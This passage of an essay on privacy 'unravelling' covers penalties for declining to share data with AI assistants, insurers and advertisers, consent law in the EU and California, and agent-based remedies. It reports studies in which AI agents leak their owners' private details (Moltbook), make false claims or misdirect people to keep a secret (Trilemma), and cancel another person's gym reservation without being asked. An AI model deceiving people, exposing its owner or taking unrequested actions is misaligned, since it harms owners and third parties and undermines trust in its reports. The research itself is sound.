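| Gemini's Keep Activity, before the November update | Saved chats and most connected apps | Yes for saved chats, and probably for some of the apps |
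| Ads in the free version of ChatGPT | Some of her free daily messages | Yes, but without the income from ads |

An assistant cannot summarise mail that it cannot read, so people who refuse that access necessarily lose the summaries. Google's old rule, which took saved history away from people who refused training, was a choice, because OpenAI already let people refuse training and keep their chats. It is less clear whether Google had to disconnect Gemini from apps such as Maps when people turned Keep Activity off. Google still kept their chats for up to 72 hours, which is long enough to look up a route in Maps and answer a question about it, and Gemini's phone and messaging tools kept working. Google may have had engineering reasons for disconnecting the other apps, but the lack of saved history doesn't explain it.

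Strausz modelled this kind of refusal offer. Users who wanted to keep their chats had to accept training, so their consent was weak evidence of what they thought of training. Google can now count the users who keep their history but refuse training, and could use that count to measure how much of the earlier consent came from tying the two together.

Paying subscribers still faced a relative penalty for declining to share data. In March 2026, Google offered Personal Intelligence, a feature that tailors Gemini's answers to a user's other Google data, only to subscribers who had Keep Activity on. Those who refused paid the same fee but did not get the feature.

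Bonggolto (2026), in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google's training pipeline*, describes the November update as a privacy overhaul. But McNeal reports that when people turn history off, Google will now keep their chats for around two months, up from 72 hours. This is an absolute penalty for users who want Google to store as little as possible, although they lose privacy rather than money.

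Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found that Gmail has no single switch for Gemini and that turning it off also removes other features. Terms can also change after a user has agreed to them. Google had long promised not to use information from Gmail or Photos for advertising. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, reports that Google can now do so if users have turned on Personal Intelligence, though they can opt out.

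Advertising is the clearest case of people losing something by refusing. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads depend on the user's current conversation, earlier chats and reactions to previous ads, though OpenAI says advertisers never see the conversations. Users can avoid ads by paying for a Plus or Pro plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* adds that Free users can also refuse them "in exchange for fewer daily free messages".

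OpenAI chose this penalty, but refusals cost it money, since ads help pay for the free service. An insurer that charges decliners what they cost as a group could defend itself in the same way. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cut in messages matches the lost income or exceeds it. The cut applies to refusing ads altogether, and OpenAI has separate controls for how it personalises them, so a user who objects only to ads based on her chats may not have to give up any messages.

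Unlike individuals, who have to opt out, business customers are excluded from training by default. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the organisation opts in, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial customers. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment with Facebook users, making sharing the default lowered the price that people put on their data.

No published study has measured whether people who refuse to share data pay more, hit lower limits or get worse answers than similar people who agree. The main evidence is the companies' own terms. So far, these have penalised refusal by tying other features to data sharing, and nothing in them depends on what refusing might reveal about the person. A driver who refuses monitoring may be expensive to insure, but a user who refuses to let her chats be used for training costs OpenAI no more to serve than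 one who agrees. She also benefits from other people's sharing, because the model she uses has learned from their chats.

### What agents post about their owners

An agent can share information that its owner never agreed to share. On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, AI agents post and their owners watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that can give an agent access to its owner's documents, notes and browser. An agent's profile can link to its owner's Twitter account. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* examined the 44,588 posts that 10,659 of these agents wrote in the network's first week.

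The researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku, read every post and flag personal information about the owner. They removed anything that already appeared in the agent's public profile and kept only the flags that the model rated as highly confident. After this filtering, 14.0% of the posts and 34.6% of the agents still had flags.

Most of the information was mild. About 27% of the agents revealed something about their owner's work, and 12% a location. Fewer revealed relationships (6.1%), daily habits (4.6%), money (4.0%) or health (1.0%). Some of the posts about money or health were very revealing, however. One agent wrote that its owner was broke, that courts had seized his bank accounts and that squatters had taken his rental properties.

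Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and rejected 12% of the highly confident flags. In the sample, the model had missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the posts it did not flag, and about 59% of its less confident flags, which the study left out, were correct. Applying these rates to all the posts gives a share of about 18%, so the 14.0% figure is conservative.

Other choices in the study could make the problem look bigger than it is. The researchers did not exclude facts that owners had made public elsewhere, such as a job advertised on Twitter. They also did not check whether the posts were true, and language models sometimes invent details. The sample consists of early adopters who sent their agents to a site built for chatting, and of about 1.6 million registered agents, only 20,894 had posted anything.

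Some owners may have told their agents to share these things, but few would have asked for the negative or mocking tone found in 47.4% of the revealing posts. Agents were also more likely to reveal something if their posts resembled their owner's tweets in topics, values, mood and style. An increase of one standard deviation in resemblance went with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in that likelihood, or 2.7 points among agents with at least three posts. The resemblance was about as strong for agents without a public profile description, so the researchers think it mostly builds up through everyday use. If they are right, an agent that has learned more about its owner is slightly more likely to reveal something about them.

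A person whose agent posts about her debts is in the same position as the drivers whose cars shared data about them. She could refuse to give a lender her bank records, and the lender could still find out about her debts on a public website.

Commercial assistants can hold much more data than these agents posted. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists emails, files, photos, calendar events, payment methods, linked bank information, and the addresses and birthdays of the user's contacts. Google uses this data to train its models and to personalise answers, which can draw on insights about the "people in your world". A friend's assistant can therefore hold data about someone who has never used one, so the friend's choice to share creates a data externality.

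### Where people would draw the line

An AI agent that tried to respect its owner's wishes would have trouble finding a rule to follow. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 Americans to judge messages that broke ordinary privacy norms in 60 situations, such as telling a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who had survived domestic violence. Each participant took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. Some imagined that the sender wrote the message, and others that the sender's AI agent wrote and sent it automatically.

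Participants accepted or rejected nine versions of each message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person. In one example, the vaguest version was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most specific version named the woman and her support group and mentioned her morning jog in the park.

In 72% of cases, people accepted some versions and rejected others. Two people who judged the same situation from the same role agreed on only 59% of the versions, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. The same person's answers also changed from one situation to the next. A single setting such as "share" or "don't share" would get many of these decisions wrong.

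Having an agent send the message made no significant difference to acceptance overall, although the estimate for information about the sender pointed towards less acceptance and narrowly missed significance. However, acceptance clearly fell more steeply as messages became more identifiable when an agent sent them. For example, recipients accepted fully identified messages about the sender 28 to 30 percentage points less often when an agent sent them. When a message gave details about someone else without identifying that person, recipients accepted it 14 to 16 points more often from an agent. Guo and colleagues found these differences between roles in an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main result.

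An insurer can't use an anonymous driving record to set a price for a particular customer. It would need a fully identified message, the kind people liked least from an agent. Using an agent could therefore increase people's dislike of being exposed, even while it reduces the effort of sharing. But participants in this study judged imaginary messages between acquaintances and were not offered a discount.

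### Keeping a secret under questioning

An owner can tell her agent to keep something private, but other people may ask the agent why it is refusing a request. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates this in a company's chat workspace, where the agents of four employees must divide up two tasks. Either Alice or Carol must take the task that involves working with Bob, and both have privately told colleagues that they avoid him because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Their agents can read these messages, but are instructed only to handle the staffing without waiting for approval. The agent running the meeting asks anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle". An agent can tell the truth, keep the secret or get its employee away from Bob, but not all three.

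The main results come from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers ran each model ten times with each of three instructions about confidentiality. Counting Alice's and Carol's agents separately gives 140 agents for each instruction.

| Instruction about private information | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected | Revealed poor preparation for the other task |
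|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 25% |
| General ban on revealing it | 29% | 29% | 47% | 12% |
| Strong and specific ban | 1% | 28% | 41% | 16% |

A false claim, such as saying that Alice is well prepared for the task without Bob, contradicts something the agent has read. Misdirection means presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The general ban cut disclosure by more than half but raised the share of agents that deceived in either way from 59% to 76%. The strong ban nearly ended disclosure, and the share that deceived was 69%, lower than under the general ban but still above 59%. Adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf did not make false claims less common.

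Under the general ban, 28 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob deceived nobody, and most of these declined to explain themselves. But other participants in the meeting kept pressing for reasons, and only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. Agents that gave the secret away usually did so in response to a deadline, a proposed coin toss or a direct yes-or-no question. Many checked their message for names but not for what a reader could work out. In a typical case, an agent wrote in a channel Bob could read that the pairing was "a hard constraint for me".

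Two commercial models behaved in broadly similar ways but handled the secret differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived nobody in 11 of 20 cases and revealed the secret more often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which rarely revealed it and used misdirection in 11 of 20 cases.

These rates come from one scenario, designed to make the three aims conflict, and Taraz and colleagues do not expect them to carry over to other settings. The rules also prevented agents from checking with their owners, the obvious way to resolve the conflict. The experiment does show that the wording of an instruction, which a company could write once for all its users, can affect what an agent reveals more than anything about its owner does.

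### If an insurer asked the agent

No insurer, employer or lender is known to have asked an applicant's AI agent for its records, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example, whose drivers cost it between $200 and $1,800 a year, accepts driving records from its customers' agents.

An agent could reduce the privacy cost, k, by finding the records, filling in the forms and comparing the offers. As in the earlier example, fewer drivers would then decline, and those who still did would each pay $1,700 instead of $1,400 if k fell from $400 to $100. But k also includes the dislike of being watched, which an agent would not reduce. The table shows the effect if an agent removes all of the effort and none of the dislike.

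| Part of the $400 that is effort | k with an agent | Drivers who share | Decliners pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400 | 50% | $1,400 |
| $100 | $300 | 62.5% | $1,500 |
| $200 | $200 | 75% | $1,600 |
| $300 | $100 | 87.5% | $1,700 |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate, because even Jin and Vasserman's estimate of $93 does not separate effort from dislike. If owners also minded an agent sending records under their name, as the results of Guo and colleagues suggest they might, k would fall by less than the effort saved, or even rise.

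Not everyone would have an agent. Suppose that half of the drivers do, with a k of $100, that the other half still have a k of $400, and that the two halves are equally risky. The premium for decliners is then $1,800 minus the square root of the average of the two squared costs:

1,800 − √((100² + 400²) / 2) ≈ 1,508

In this example, a driver without an agent who declines to share her records now pays about $108 more than she did before anyone had an agent. About 76% of drivers with agents share their records, compared with 57% of those without. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues warned in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that assistants may give their users abilities that other people can't get. Here, people without an agent also pay more because other people have one.

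Agents could make refusals easier to recognise too. An insurer could ask every customer's agent for data at every renewal and expect an answer in seconds, so it could no longer put a missing answer down to forgetfulness. An agent could also explain the kind of vague terms that put people off in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, leaving fewer innocent reasons to refuse. None of this has happened yet, but *Trilemma* offers some indirect support, as it found that agents that openly declined to explain themselves faced more questions.

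An agent might accept an offer that its owner would have refused. If she told it only to find the cheapest insurance, it might sign her up for monitoring because monitored policies cost less. Agents sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. Taraz and colleagues mention a widely reported case from August 2026 in which a man asked whether his agent could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's reservation.

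### Whether an agent's answer proves anything

Unravelling depends on records that people can withhold but not fake, and an agent's own statements don't meet that condition. In *Trilemma*, agents made false claims without being told to deceive, so an insurer would have little reason to believe an agent that described its owner as a careful driver. A record that the agent passed on from the car or a bank would be more convincing if the insurer could check its source.

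Chat histories are harder to trust because users can control what they contain. ChatGPT users can delete chats before exporting their history, or use temporary chats, which OpenAI leaves out of it. Someone could discuss her illness in a temporary chat and then share a history that doesn't mention it. An insurer that reasoned like the buyer in Milgrom's model would assume the worst about whatever was left out. It would give no discount for a history that showed no illness, so it would have no reason to charge more when someone didn't share one. The ability to delete chats therefore also protects people who refuse to share them. It would protect them less if providers began to certify that a history was complete.

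An agent might also be able to prove a single fact and keep the rest private, for example that its owner drove fewer than 8,000 miles last year, without showing where. Sharers would give away less, but decliners could end up worse off, because a narrower proof would lower k, as saving effort would. Soleymanian and colleagues found that sign-ups rose after an insurer stopped storing locations, which is some evidence that narrower requests bring more people in. Proving only a range of values would not prevent this harm to decliners when insurers compete, for the reasons given earlier.

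### Refusing on everyone's behalf

A company could instead program all its agents to turn down such requests, so these refusals would reveal nothing about the owners. Suppose half of the drivers have agents like this and k is zero for the rest. Decliners would pay about $1,137, compared with $1,800 if everyone chose freely. If three quarters of drivers had such agents, decliners would pay about $1,057, close to the $1,000 that everyone paid before the scheme.

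*Trilemma* suggests that a company could build agents that keep such a secret, since the strong instruction cut disclosure to 1% in the simulation. But the rule might not last. In the first case, a driver who costs $400 a year to insure would pay $737 more than she costs to insure, which she could save by sharing her record. She would want to switch the rule off, and a rival company could attract her by letting her. As the safest drivers left, the premium for everyone still covered by the rule would rise, and the next-safest would have more reason to leave.

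## Safeguards built on consent, and the alternatives

A company whose agents all turn down data requests is trying to stop unravelling at the point where a person decides whether to share. Safeguards could also apply when a firm asks for data, when it draws a conclusion from a refusal, or when it sets the person's terms using what it has learned. Most privacy law focuses on the decision and tries to ensure that people can refuse freely. That can stop a firm from deliberately making refusal unpleasant, but it does much less about an insurer that asks politely and then charges people who decline premiums that match what they cost to insure.

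### Europe's rules on free consent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a firm that relies on consent must be able to show that people gave it freely. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse "without detriment". Under Article 7(4), regulators must take "utmost account" of whether a firm makes a service conditional on data it does not need for that service. Strausz thinks this wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

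Much of the argument about whether companies may charge people who refuse data collection has concerned Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta's users must be able to refuse unnecessary data collection and still use the service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta told European users to accept full tracking or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads.

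Critics call this model "consent or pay". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded in an April 2024 opinion that "in most cases" large platforms could not get valid consent by offering only those two options, as quoted in Ginn's *EDPB Adopts Opinion on the Validity of the “Consent or Pay” Model*. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* lists the board's concerns, including fees high enough to push people into consenting and the exclusion of people who refuse.

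The Digital Markets Act is stricter, but it binds only "gatekeepers", a few very large platforms that the European Commission designates. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by a federation of consumer organisations, explains that Meta must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse consent. Meta may not degrade that service or design its screens to steer people towards consent. The Current reports that in April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's original two options broke the act and fined the company €200 million.

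By then Meta had added a free version with less personalised ads, and it revised the options again in January 2026. The European Commission welcomed the revision in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) and promised to gather evidence on how many people took it up. A Commission spokesman said in a report carried by LexisNexis that Meta's commitment did not automatically close the case.

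BEUC thinks the new version still breaks the law. Users choose between paying and seeing ads before they learn that the less personalised option exists, and Meta warns those who pick that option that ad breaks may interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that missing data cannot explain the breaks, because Meta could show less personalised ads without them. Meta presumably uses the breaks to recover some of the income it loses on those ads. BEUC is campaigning for penalties against Meta, but its argument gives a usable test of what a company offers people who refuse to share data, which is whether anything they lose follows directly from the missing data. An assistant that cannot summarise mail it cannot read passes this test, while Google's old practice of withholding saved chats from people who refused training fails it.

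Smaller companies have lost cases too. Newswav's *Austrian newspaper’s pay or consent model violates EU privacy rules* reports that an Austrian court ruled against the newspaper *Der Standard* in August 2025. Readers had to accept or reject all tracking at once, and the court held that they must be able to consent to particular uses. The newspaper had argued that it needed tracking and statistics to sell the ads that funded its free version.

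These rules do little for a driver who refuses monitoring. An insurer is not a gatekeeper, and it can argue that Article 7(4) does not apply because it needs driving data to sell a policy priced on driving. It would probably also pass BEUC's test, because it cannot offer someone a careful driver's price without data on how they drive. Italian insurers have continued to sell large numbers of policies with recorders since the GDPR took effect.

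### Fewer requests and easier refusals

Refusing also takes effort. In the model by Anderson and colleagues, a nuisance equivalent to $1 stopped everyone from opting out. The Austrian privacy group noyb cites studies in which only 3% to 10% of people want online tracking, although cookie banners with hidden "no" buttons can get up to 90% to consent. In autumn 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the banners with an automatic signal, set once in a browser or device, that websites would have to respect. People could still have consented to tracking on particular sites, and media companies would have been exempt.

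A signal like this would make refusing effortless. If browsers sent it by default, refusal would also reveal almost nothing about the person. But the signal would not stop a site from giving worse terms to people who refused.

The EU's member governments removed the signal from their draft in June 2026. Noyb blames lobbying by Google and other advertising companies. MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026) reports that 19 organisations, businesses and academics campaigned in September to keep it. The governments agreed on a position with a weaker protection, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

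The same position would reduce the role of consent in training AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that developers could use personal data to build and run AI systems without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this ground, but lawyers disagree about whether the law allows it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and any part of the text could still change.

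Gatekeepers might still have to ask users for consent. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* describes joint guidelines from the Commission and the data protection board on how the two European laws fit together. Under these guidelines, a gatekeeper needs separate consent to combine a user's data across its services, including for AI training, and cannot rely on legitimate interest instead.

This is one of the places where consent works, because people can refuse to let OpenAI or Anthropic train on their chats without losing any listed feature. Removing consent would weaken that protection. A person could probably still use the GDPR's general right to object to the use of her data, but she would have to know about that right and act on it, as under any opt-out scheme.

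### California's limit on the price of refusing

California's Consumer Privacy Act forbids businesses from discriminating against people who use their privacy rights, but it allows a different price or quality of service if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. Ad breaks that recovered no more than Meta's lost income might therefore be lawful in California, although they fail BEUC's test in Europe.

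How much protection this gives depends on how a business values one person's data. In the earlier example based on Bergemann and colleagues' model, a producer pays $1,262.50 for the data of a hundred consumers, an average of about $12.63 each. If one consumer withheld her data, the producer could predict demand almost as well from the other ninety-nine, whose data would be worth $1,262.37, so the marginal value of hers is about 13 cents. California's regulations let a business choose among several valuation methods, including average and marginal value, so the same firm could justify a penalty of about 13 cents or about $12.63.

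A limit based on marginal value would become stricter as more people shared, because each person's data would add less to what the firm already knew. Such a limit would suit firms that use data to learn about customers in general. It would work less well for an insurer that wants to know about a particular driver, because a neighbour's record cannot fully replace hers.

A fixed limit would be simpler. Suppose the insurer whose drivers cost between $200 and $1,800 a year may charge decliners at most $200 more than the lowest-paying sharer. Suppose also that drivers don't mind sharing their data and that the insurer must still cover its claims. Drivers who cost less than $900 would share and pay $900. Those who cost between $900 and $1,100 would share and pay their own cost, and the rest would decline and pay $1,100. Without the limit, decliners would pay $1,800.

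The insurer would then lose $350 on the average decliner and make the same amount on the average driver who pays $900. It would have a reason to drive decliners away with slow service or to stop advertising to them. Any rule that holds a price below cost creates this problem, so a limit on the penalty also needs a duty to sell to everyone on similar terms.

### Peppet's remedies and his doubts

Peppet thought that a ban on using information had a better chance of stopping unravelling than a ban on asking for it or disclosing it. American employers may not ask applicants about disabilities, and rules under a federal education law bar questions about marital status. But a study of résumés that Peppet cites found that applicants often volunteer such details.

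Banning disclosure would mean policing what people say about themselves, which Peppet thought would be unconstitutional in most settings. He also expected people to find substitutes for the banned information. Some American colleges, for example, promise to ignore applicants' finances and do not ask about them. They can still favour richer students by admitting more people through early decision, a binding process that poorer students avoid because it prevents them from comparing financial aid offers.

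Another idea was to make disclosure impossible. Peppet mentions a proposal by James Miller and Lixin Gao for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that they themselves could not open. During a scandal, the public would then have no reason to treat a president's failure to release the diary as a confession. A chatbot that kept no history would protect its users in a similar way, because an insurer could not fault them for not handing over chats that did not exist. But users would lose the assistant's memory, one of the main reasons to let it keep their data.

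The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids health insurers to ask for genetic test results or use them, and similar rules apply to employers. The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Congress considered it for more than a decade, and Peppet noted that many people doubted that regulators could fully prevent the use of genetic information.

Such a ban is easiest to justify for genes, because nobody can change theirs to earn a lower premium. People can change how they drive, so a ban on using driving habits removes an incentive to drive better. Peppet observed that America's strongest bans on use concern race, sex and genes, where voters broadly agree that discrimination is wrong. He expected voters to have little sympathy for people hiding criminal records or poor qualifications.

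His main doubt about a ban on using volunteered data was that people with good records would oppose it. He expected many of them to be educated, rich and influential. Each new disclosure would also look harmless or even useful by itself, so its opponents would struggle to explain their objections.

Peppet did see some grounds for hope. California, New York and Connecticut acted against car-rental companies' use of satellite tracking soon after the first complaints, and several states banned employers from requiring implanted identity chips before any employer had tried it. He thought legislators acted faster in these cases because satellite tracking and implanted chips are easier to picture than a database.

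### Agents that decline on their owners' behalf

In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) propose using software to make refusal practical. They are responding to an argument by the law professors Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu that courts should not enforce privacy terms that nobody reads. Pasquale and Carter expect companies to react to such a rule by asking for the same permissions in short, clear requests. They doubt that people would read even those, and suggest letting an "automated consumer agent" reject objectionable ones.

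Such an agent could interview its owner about privacy and then judge each request as she would. But an earlier system, CLAUDETTE, trained on fifty consumer contracts, missed about 20% of potentially unfair clauses. American law already allows software agents to make binding contracts, so an agent that accepted the wrong terms could commit its owner to them. It is unclear when she could recover her losses from the developer.

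Pasquale and Carter want several laws to support these agents. Companies have used legal threats to stop tools that act on a customer's account, so Pasquale and Carter suggest giving customers a right to grant an agent access. They would also bar firms from cutting off existing customers who refuse new data terms. That rule would protect people from losing a service they already depend on, but it would not stop a company from charging them more when a yearly policy comes up for renewal.

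They also worry that the firms collecting the data would supply the agents. Trade associations could promote agents that play down the risks of sharing or collect data themselves, and app stores run by large technology companies could rank lenient agents above strict ones. Possible remedies include licences, compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest, agents built or subsidised by governments, and a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to put the owner's interests first).

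A duty of loyalty would protect an agent's owner from the company that made the agent, but it would not protect decliners from other people's agents. If an insurer offers a careful driver $600 off for sharing her record and she does not mind being watched, a loyal agent should accept. Loyal agents acting for millions of careful drivers would unravel the market faster than disloyal agents that sometimes gave bad advice. The agents described earlier that refuse every request protect decliners, but only by acting against the interests of some of their owners.

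Pasquale and Carter recognise the related problem that people may sell their data for small sums without realising what everyone's data are worth together. They suggest, as a starting point for discussion, that firms pay people at least 66% of the value of their data. In the earlier example of two users whose data have a correlation of 0.9, the platform already pays $89 for information worth $125 to it, or 71%, yet each user ends up $81 worse off. In the example of a hundred consumers, the rule would raise each person's payment from 37.5 cents to about $8.33, which is still less than half of the $18.94 that each loses to the producer's pricing.

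For these reasons they do not want agents to replace public rules. If the companies that weaken privacy also controlled the tools for defending it, commercial decisions would replace public policy. They say strong regulation may well be the "first-best" solution, but they propose agents as a second-best because they think the United States is very unlikely to pass such regulation at the federal level.

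### Proving one fact

An agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that its owner's expected claims fall below a certain level without revealing her record. Such proofs make sharing more attractive, and insurers competing for the safest drivers would ask for increasingly precise ones.

A rule could stop that by limiting insurers to one standard proof. The table uses the same drivers, who cost from $200 to $1,800 a year, and assumes that everyone who can give the proof does.

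| The proof shows that a driver costs less than | Drivers who can give it | They pay | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 12.5% | $300 | $1,100 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $600 | $1,400 |
| $1,600 | 87.5% | $900 | $1,700 |

If a standard is so high that only excellent drivers can prove they meet it, drivers who offer no proof suffer little harm, because most other drivers offer none either. But the few who offer no proof look very risky when nearly everyone can meet the standard, even if they could have given it and refused on principle. Online age checks have this problem, since almost every adult can prove they are over 18 and a site is likely to treat anyone who won't as a child. A designer who wanted to protect people who decline would therefore set a demanding standard, although an easy one may seem fairer.

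### The case for letting people share

If a law stops insurers from using driving records, careful drivers lose the benefit of lower premiums. A driver who costs $400 a year to insure would pay $1,000 under pooling, $600 of it towards other people's crashes. Accurate prices can also improve decisions about how much to drive. Someone who costs $1,800 to insure but pays only $1,000 may drive more than she would if she paid the full $1,800.

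The safety argument against banning monitoring is stronger. Jin and Vasserman estimated that a full six months of monitoring cuts claims by almost 30% among drivers who accept it. Pedestrians and other motorists benefit too, so a ban would harm both them and the monitored drivers. Claims are an indirect measure of safety, since they include scraped bumpers as well as deaths, and neither Jin and Vasserman nor Soleymanian and colleagues counted lives saved.

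Rules on what firms may do with data can also reduce how much they collect. In Jin and Vasserman's simulation, an insurer that had to share its monitoring records with rivals offered drivers much less to join its monitoring program.

These benefits have to be counted separately from the discounts, which only move money between drivers unless monitoring changes how people drive. If the careful driver values her privacy at $100, she gains $500 after subtracting that loss, but the gain comes from people whom the insurer now charges more, including some equally careful drivers who refused monitoring for reasons unrelated to driving.

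People may also individually accept a scheme that they would have rejected as a group. In the example with a privacy cost of $100, 87.5% of drivers sign up, although 56% would have had reason to vote against the scheme beforehand. A ban on using the records would follow the majority's preference but take away the gains of the other 44%.

If monitoring led people to drive more safely and cut each sharer's claims by $150, everyone would share and 53% would be better off than before. In this example, the majority's vote changes when the saving on claims exceeds the privacy cost.

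By Jin and Vasserman's figures, six months of monitoring would save about $49 in claims on the average driver, who would need to be paid $93 to accept it. On this rough comparison, monitoring is worthwhile for the minority who mind it least but not for the average driver. The comparison leaves out harm that liability insurance does not pay for, which could be large because the losses from a death far exceed what most policies cover. But drivers who refused monitoring may also respond to it less than those who accepted. The figures support offering monitoring to volunteers more than they support pushing everyone into it.

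Peppet also describes a view, held by the legal scholars Paul Schwartz and Julie Cohen among others, that privacy benefits society as well as the individual. People need some freedom from scrutiny to form their own opinions, and democracy depends on their doing so. A braking record reveals little about a person's opinions, but a chat history can contain her unfinished thoughts about politics, religion or her marriage. She might stop writing such thoughts down if she expected an employer to ask for the history. Sharing chat histories also has no obvious benefit as large as the reduction in crashes from sharing driving data, so the case for restricting their use is stronger.

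### When nearly everyone else agrees

A safeguard that depends on many people refusing fails when few refuse. The table compares the rules for the drivers who cost the insurer $200 to $1,800 a year. The comparison is based on the assumptions that sharing causes no loss of privacy, that nobody's driving changes and that premiums must cover the insurer's claims. The last column shows the price for a careful driver who may share whatever the rule allows.

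| Rule | Step it affects | Decliner pays | Driver who costs $400 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may refuse | Choice | $1,800 | $400 |
| 1% of drivers have agents that always refuse | Choice | $1,655 | $400 |
| 50% of drivers have agents that always refuse | Choice | $1,137 | $400 |
| Insurers may accept only proof of costs below $1,000 | Use | $1,400 | $600 |
| Insurers must treat decliners as average drivers | Inference | $1,200 | $600 |
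| Decliners may pay at most $200 more than any sharer | Use | $1,100 | $900 |
| Insurers may not use driving records | Use | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Drivers keep the right to refuse in every row of the table, but the cost of refusing varies by $800. Agents that always refuse protect decliners well when half of all drivers have one, but poorly when only one in a hundred does. The limits set by the rules on inference and use do not depend on how many other people are willing to share. Of these rules, the ones that protect decliners most also leave the careful driver with the smallest discount, because the money to protect decliners comes out of that discount.

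That trade-off is specific to firms that want data to sort people, such as insurers, lenders and employers. It largely disappears when a firm wants data to improve its product. If nearly everyone lets an AI company train on their chats, one more person's chats add almost nothing to the model, so a rule that she must get an equivalent service if she refuses would cost the company little. The rule would also protect her no matter how many others had agreed. It is harder to apply to ads, because each user who refuses personalised ads costs the company some income.

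As explained earlier, more capable agents would weaken protections that rely on effort or forgetfulness, but they might make some bans easier to enforce. An interviewer's improper question usually leaves no record, while a request from an insurer's system to a customer's agent leaves a log that a regulator can inspect. Lawmakers could also forbid companies to build agents that send certain records, such as chat histories, to insurers. This would restrict people's speech less than the bans on disclosure that Peppet rejected, because they could still hand over the records themselves, though the extra effort would discourage some of them.

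The consent rules don't stop a firm from predicting something about a decliner from other people's records, or from her own records elsewhere. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) gives the example of someone who turns off location tracking in a social media app but leaves it on for a ride-hailing app. Limits on use can cover such cases. So can the right Sun proposed, which would let a customer forbid an insurer to use another person's record to set her price. Both depend on someone being able to check what the insurer's system relied on. A regulator could submit the same application twice, with and without the forbidden record available to the system, and compare the quotes. This test would miss the influence of a record used to train the system.
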